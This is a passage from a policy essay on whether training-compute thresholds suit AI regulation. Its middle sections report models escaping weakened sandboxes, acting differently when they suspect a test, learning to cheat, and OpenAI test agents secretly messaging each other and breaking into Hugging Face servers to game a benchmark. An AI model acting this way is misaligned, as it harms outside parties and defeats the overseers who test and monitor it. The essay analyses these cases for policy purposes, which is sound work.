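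Even a capable biology model supplies only part of what an attacker would need, because it can't provide materials or laboratory experience, or explain a procedure in plain language as a general model can. Specialised models are therefore probably more useful to experts, and general models to amateurs. Because they help different people at different stages, no single compute figure marks when both become dangerous.

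### Harms from models already in use

Hooker objects that compute thresholds target future dangers and exclude models already in use. When she wrote in 2024, no model in use had reached the American threshold, and she expected the European one to affect only a handful. Yet smaller models were already producing made-up facts and biased or abusive text, and helping people spread disinformation. She also points out that none of the policies explained why its threshold was set at 10^25 or 10^26.

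Some of her evidence supports a link between scale and harm. She cites studies in which larger models produced more toxic text and were more likely to memorise rare items from their training data, which can expose private information. Scale may therefore help predict these harms, but they appear far below 10^25 FLOP, so the thresholds are much too high to catch them.

These everyday harms are mild compared with a catastrophe, but they add up because so many people use the models. If a model answers 100 million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 is abusive, it gives 1,000 abusive answers a day. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, and a single successful attempt might cause one. Hooker is right that the thresholds don't cover everyday harms. That is a flaw only if lawmakers meant them to, but it leaves a gap if no other law covers those harms.

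Her remark that few models would be covered has dated quickly, since about thirty had passed the European threshold by April 2025.

### Safeguards and access

Models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, cites DeepSeek's models as an example of those that SB 53's threshold would miss but that still carry risks. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In hijacking, an outsider gets a model to follow planted instructions, and in jailbreaking, a user gets it to ignore its own rules.

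DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so it can't monitor everyone who uses them or cut anyone off. OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved customers use their models' strongest cyber skills. Epoch AI thinks these restrictions are probably why, up to July 2026, the most capable models had mainly helped defenders. It points to a large rise in the number of serious software vulnerabilities disclosed and repaired.

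How long this lasts depends on when open-weight models catch up. GLM-5.2's lag of four to seven months offers some guidance, but Epoch AI warns that it may not apply to Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both were far above the earlier trend. When an open-weight model reaches their level, it will probably have used less compute, since methods keep improving. Access to these skills could then widen suddenly without any model setting a record for compute.

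### Misbehaviour can fall as models improve

A model that breaks rules without being asked to can do harm even if all its users mean well. Anthropic tests for this by giving models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them, and counting how often they use passwords, files or other resources from outside it. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5 used outside resources in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

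Anthropic's models became more capable over the same months, as the company's index shows. If compute indicated misbehaviour because it increases capability, the rate of misbehaviour should have risen, but the rate fell by a factor of more than twelve.

The rate may have fallen less in real use than in tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 80% of scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1% means a rate of 15.5% when it suspects nothing. For this to explain the whole fall from 39%, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios, even if Mythos 5 never did. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and had almost the same low rate, which is evidence against this explanation,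 though a model can suspect a test without saying so.

Changes in reinforcement learning (RL) are a more likely cause of differences in behaviour. Anthropic has several thousand RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kaplan as saying that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment accidentally rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat. Developers also use RL to teach models to be honest and harmless, as Kaplan notes, so more of it can make behaviour better or worse. Training can take the same number of operations whether the environment is flawed or sound.

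Kaplan worries that limits on pretraining alone would push developers toward more RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A compute total that includes RL would not solve this, because it would not distinguish good RL from bad.

Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* describes one case in which Claude Opus 4.7 realised that the target was real and carried on, and another in which an internal model realised this and stopped.

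Incidents can increase even as the rate of misbehaviour falls. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious as capabilities improve. Both could happen while models become better behaved. If the rate of misbehaviour falls to a third while developers run ten times as many agents, incidents more than triple.

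### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Most of the activity came from IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test what the models could do.

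During training in May, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. Leaders responded to a related security problem in early July but didn't realise how significant it was, and the tests resumed after some repairs. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents searched other companies' systems for answers. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000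 recorded events.

The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed the test would not accept them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI later gave outside researchers access to information about the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days and published a 91-page report, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

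The models' skill was necessary for all this. Epoch AI says the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, and argues that earlier cyber tests had already shown frontier models to be capable of such attacks when their safeguards were off. The models' willingness to attack was harder to foresee. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to IM1, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during the run, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

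In that run, misbehaviour rose with compute. But more training should increase misbehaviour only if it rewards the wrong behaviour, and the low rates in Anthropic's later models suggest that developers can prevent much of it.

Weak safeguards also played a part. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, claiming that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements.

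The agents mainly responsible also did an exceptional amount of reasoning, and their messages let them pool the computing power of separate test runs. None of this counts toward training compute. Hooker had warned in 2024 that compute used while a model is running can greatly change the model's risk.

### Whether a threshold would have covered the incident

According to IT之家, McCandlish says that a 10^26 FLOP threshold, used alone, left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic's compute figures can't support this claim because they don't cover OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes IM1 as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the model's relative size but not its training compute.

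California decided that the hack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Compute is one possible reason, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident is another. The definition covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that injured nobody could fail to meet these conditions however much compute was used to train the model.

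Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill's main threshold was also 10^26 FLOP. If Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, he presumably does not think compute was the obstacle.

Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This would fit a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but it would equally fit a larger model, because the European and Californian laws also define incidents differently. McCandlish's claim is therefore plausible, especially since Anthropic has reached the frontier below 10^26 FLOP, but these legal outcomes don't confirm it.

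If he is right, the incident is evidence that the 10^26 threshold is too high, but it doesn't show that compute is unrelated to danger. IM1 was among the most capable models in existence and came from a company with enormous computing power, so a lower threshold could have covered it.

Even a lower compute threshold would not have identified what made the models dangerous in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI offers customers the same model, with the same training compute but stronger safeguards.

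## What a regulator can rest on a compute figure

A regulator can use training compute to decide which developers to question. It can also presume that a model above a threshold is risky, as long as the developer has a fair chance to prove otherwise. Compute is a poor basis for an absolute limit. A low limit would stop many harmless models, and developers with better methods would soon be able to build dangerous models under a high one. Other measures track capability more closely, but most become available later or are harder for outsiders to check.

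### What each error costs

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. How serious each error is depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

The mildest use of a compute figure is as a filter to select models for closer examination. The developer of a model above the threshold answers questions, tests the model and reports the results. If the model is harmless, the developer and the regulator have lost some staff time. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, it may be released without anyone outside the company examining it, and the first sign of danger may be an accident. Heim and Koessler mention a similar filter at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a thorough assessment only if it does.

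A presumption, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, treats every model above the threshold as risky until its developer shows otherwise. Catching a harmless model is a more serious error here, because the developer has to meet the full set of duties until the regulator accepts its evidence. If the threshold misses a risky model, the regulator bears the burden of proof. The AI Act lets the European Commission correct a miss by classifying a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, training data and number of users, but the Commission has to notice the model first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also treat compute as evidence, for example when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

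A ceiling forbids anyone to train a model above the threshold. If a forbidden model would have been harmless, society loses its benefits. This error is also the hardest to discover, because nobody can test a model that was never trained. A ceiling can also miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold, which is a serious problem because the developer has obeyed the law.

A simple formula shows how accurate the threshold has to be in each case. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the loss from missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of catching a harmless one. Covering the model is worthwhile if

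p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose failing to cover a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. If covering a harmless one does 5 units, the law should cover any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. That threshold rises to 13% if covering a harmless model does 15 units of harm, and to 33% if it does 50.

### A hundred invented models

Suppose developers release 100 models, and 12 of them could cause a catastrophe without extra precautions. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the evidence, in which dangerous models are more common at high compute, with some exceptions at both high and low compute.

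| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | 60 | 2 | 58 | 3% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 28 | 4 | 24 | 14% |
| Above 10^26 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% |

The next table counts both errors under each threshold and adds up the penalties. The penalty for each missed model is 100 units. The penalty for each harmless model caught is 5 units under a filter, 15 under a presumption and 50 under a ceiling.

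| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Cost as a filter | Cost as a presumption | Cost as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10^26 | 6 | 6 | 630 | 690 | 900 |
| 10^25 | 2 | 30 | 350 | 650 | 1,700 |

The lower threshold is clearly better than the higher one as a filter, and the two are nearly equal as presumptions. As a ceiling, the lower threshold is worse than no rule, even though it makes the same errors as it does when used as a filter.

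The table assumes that catching a dangerous model always prevents the loss, which makes the filter look better than it is. In practice, the follow-up tests also have to find the danger. If they find it only half the time, the filter's cost rises to 850 units at a threshold of 10^25 and 930 at 10^26. The lower threshold is still better, but the quality of the tests matters more than the choice of threshold.

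In this example, the ceiling at 10^26 is better than no rule, but the advantage would not last. If methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer can match any of these models with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. Developers might then be able to build four of the six dangerous models above 10^26 while staying below the ceiling. A filter loses accuracy at the same rate, but a regulator can lower it with few drawbacks, whereas lowering a ceiling forbids additional harmless models.

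### Which way the threshold should move

Heim and Koessler accept compute only as a filter, and their reasoning is consistent with the table. They think a crude measure should trigger duties that cost little and are easy to reverse, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. For example, a developer might have to protect a model's weights from theft as a precaution, but could relax the protection if tests showed the model was harmless. They approve of the AI Act's presumption because developers can rebut it.

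They make an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few wealthy companies, and one of them has proposed elsewhere that the largest providers of computing power should have to verify who their customers are. The exception is based on which companies can afford to comply, and it doesn't make compute any better at identifying dangerous models.

Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to move the threshold, but they list reasons for moving it in both directions. Regulators might lower the threshold because better methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous. They might raise it because cheaper chips bring smaller developers above it, or if experience shows that the models it covers are safe.

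These reasons soon require different thresholds. If a regulator starts at 10^25 FLOP and wants to keep tracking the same level of capability, sixfold annual gains in efficiency would require it to lower the threshold to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. That is less than Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, and a run of that size costs about $200,000 at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. If the regulator instead wants to follow the largest runs, and these grow fourfold a year, it would have to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period, almost 600 times the lower figure. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to watch for a particular dangerous ability or for whatever the leading developers build next.

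### How many models a threshold would cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many. They assumed AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% of it going to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

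They also considered a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The table shows their median forecasts. The two middle columns count all models released up to the end of each year, while the last column counts only those released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
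|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Subtracting the median for the end of 2027 from the median for the end of 2028 suggests that a regulator would have roughly 48 new models to deal with in 2028 above 10^25, 34 above 10^26, and 15 under the moving threshold.

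Kumar and Manning checked the method by using it to reproduce the counts from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They think their medians are probably too low, because the database of notable models they used leaves out many smaller ones. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models are below 10^26 suggests that fewer models may pass the higher threshold than they forecast.

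The European Commission also won't have to oversee every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe and the law may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total. If there are too many models to handle, Kumar and Manning say governments could either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules.

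A moving threshold would keep the workload steady, but a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers keep secret. One developer could also raise the threshold for everyone by training an unusually large model. If the largest run of 2026 took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year. And an ability that was dangerous when only the leading developers had it doesn't become safe because they have since trained larger models. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

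### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, but described that figure as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish argues that some highly capable models fall below 10^26. He also says that regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

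David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected to the proposed 10^25-FLOP threshold on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He thinks the threshold is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also apply to much weaker ones. He also argues that large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones, which would give established companies an advantage.

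The gap is less than ten times for the Claude models that advanced the frontier below 10^26 FLOP. His point about costs is stronger, because many start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. But it applies mainly to a threshold that covers every developer, and Anthropic's proposal covers only large ones. How well that protects small companies depends on the definition of "large", though California's revenue test would exempt almost any start-up.

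Exempting small developers has a downside too. In the invented example, 24 harmless models and 4 dangerous ones lie between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose small developers made 15 of the harmless models and 1 of the dangerous ones. Exempting them would lose 100 units in either case, but it would save 75 units under a filter and 225 under a presumption. On these numbers, a regulator should question small developers as well, but spare them the heavier duties. SB 53 already divides its duties this way above its own threshold.

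### Regulating companies

The policy writer Dean Ball opposes using compute thresholds in any lasting policy. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, he argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry as compute gets cheaper, so lawmakers have to raise it to protect start-ups. But he adds that developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. He accepted the threshold in President Biden's order as a temporary way of getting OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government.

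The cost test in SB 1047 was meant to solve the first half of the dilemma. Later versions of the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, the effective threshold would have reached about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. This spares small companies, but it makes the second half of the dilemma worse. Ball thinks the bill would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

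Ball also warns that developers may learn to train one model across many data centres. Several proposals would have required data centres to identify any customer who uses enough compute to train a covered model. To avoid this, a developer could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among four companies' data centres, so that each company would see only 2.5 × 10^25. Ball doesn't expect the leading American companies to do this, and in 2024 nobody knew how well it would work across different owners and types of chip. The run's total would also be unchanged, so the developer would still be breaking the law if it failed to report the model. But outsiders would find it harder to verify that total, and outside verification is one of the main reasons for using compute.

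In 2025, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. Developments since then have strengthened their case. A company-based rule would have covered GPT-5 and the 2026 Claude models whatever the size of their final training runs, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars a year on computing. It could also cover experiments, research done by AI agents, and models used only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

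Spending is easy for a regulator to check, because companies already keep accounts and auditors examine them. It is also known before a model exists. But it identifies only companies, so a regulator still has to test their models to find out which are dangerous. It would also miss a small company that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download. For example, the spending criterion in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 might not cover a company like DeepSeek.

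A law can combine compute with company size in two ways. It can cover only models that are above a compute threshold and come from a large company, as Anthropic proposes. This covers fewer harmless models than the threshold alone would, but misses more dangerous ones. A broader law would cover any model that is above the threshold or comes from a company with high spending, so it would miss fewer dangerous models but include more harmless ones. The narrower law is better suited to burdensome duties, and the broader one to light duties.

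### Other measures of a model

| Measure | What it tracks | When a regulator can have it | Who can check it | How easily a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability across wide ranges, but poorly among rivals | Before training | Companies that rent out chips | With difficulty, except by using better methods |
| Capability tests | The abilities tested | Once there is a model to test | Testers with access to the model | Fairly easily, by hiding abilities |
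| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | General ability | After several benchmark results | Anyone who can run the benchmarks | Less easily if some benchmarks are secret |
| Effective compute | Capability, if the efficiency estimate is right | Before training | Almost nobody outside the company | Easily, by understating efficiency |
| Company spending | The leading companies, but not their models | Before training | Auditors | With difficulty, though partners could share the cost |
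| Pretraining loss | Ability after pretraining, but not gains from RL | During pretraining | Auditors with access to the model | Easily without auditors |

Capability tests come closest to what a regulator wants to know, but the results depend on how testers run them. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that standard tests limit how much compute an AI agent may use. Raising the limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and even the apparent speed of progress. In March 2026, the institute published results suggesting that tests with modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks. A legal threshold based on a test would therefore have to state how much compute the agent gets. A model that passed could still be dangerous if a criminal group could afford ten times as much.

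A single test also covers only a few abilities. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that governments learn to measure capability with a combined scale such as the ECI. The scale would include some private benchmarks, so that developers couldn't prepare for them, and outside organisations would be allowed to test companies' internal models.

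The ECI would be an imprecise legal threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the law set a threshold at 155, nobody could be confident which side the model was on. The range is almost 7 points wide, which is about six months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The scale can also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026. A law that referred to the index would need to specify a version, or a model's legal status could change even if the model stayed the same.

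The index may work better for detecting when progress speeds up across the whole field. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. A regulator could use such a signal to decide when to lower a compute threshold or ask for more tests, without judging a single model by a difference of a few points.

A regulator could set its threshold in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than training compute but is much harder to measure. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the law measures efficiency relative to 2023. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the model's effective compute is about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. At the lower estimate of 2.7-fold, it is 1.6 × 10^26, and at the higher estimate of 20-fold, it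 is 6.4 × 10^28, about 400 times as much. These growth rates are averages for the whole field, and a particular developer may be far more or less efficient. To get a more accurate figure for one developer, a regulator would have to study its secret methods.

Heim and Koessler prefer to combine measures, using compute with capability tests to find the most capable models and compute with the number of users to find the most widely used ones. The first filter still has to be something a regulator can measure easily and early. Judging by the table, company spending appears to be the only alternative to training compute that meets this condition.

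### Limits on pretraining loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal by Pachocki that would turn a measurement into a limit. Developers would agree on a level of loss, together with other measurements, and commit not to go beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" in advance as a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached the milestone, they could agree on the next limit.

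Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss should remain a useful measure even if AI does most of the research. A limit on loss also avoids the main weakness of a limit on compute, because better methods bring a developer to the limit sooner by lowering its model's loss. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and called loss a natural measure to set limits on.

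Anthropic replied in December. Kaplan praised Pachocki for sharing the data and agreed that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But 凤凰网科技 describes three drawbacks he sees in using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker, for example by changing how it trains the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its loss would become infinite as soon as Z appeared in the test text, because the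 logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Suppose, in a subtler version, that one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 10^−26. The negative natural logarithm of 10^−26 is about 60, so the average loss rises by 0.06. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.76, an increase almost as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its loss.

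The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who defended Pachocki's post, replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that correcting for the difference is easy. Larsen and colleagues also think an outside organisation could easily create a shared set of test text. Mowshowitz adds that the trend within each company matters more at first than comparisons between companies.

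Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what companies would do while the limit was in force. Companies would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't fully use, and this unused progress, known as an overhang, would build up. If a company later broke the agreement, or the limit rose, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern about companies using the time to find better training methods.

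They still conclude that the proposal "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". An overhang does harm only if the faster progress after the limit is lifted outweighs the time gained, and developers might lift it gradually or never. RL leaves a gap in the proposal, but they think a partial standard is better than none because developers could add to it later. They are less confident that the limit would hold back the most important ability. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for RL to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build stronger AI despite the limit. Their support also depends on a reasonable outside organisation deciding whether companies have complied, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

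Kaplan would keep loss as a measurement and add the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine these with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much firmer version, in which a company could not use a model for AI research until about nine months after finishing its training. A regulator would then need to know only when training ended and what the company used the model for, and would not have to measure capability.

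Another of their options would control compute directly. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, and auditors inside the companies would check how the compute was divided. This rule requires only that AI research as a whole can't go faster without more compute, even if training compute doesn't predict what a particular model can do. Better methods could weaken the link between compute and the speed of research too.
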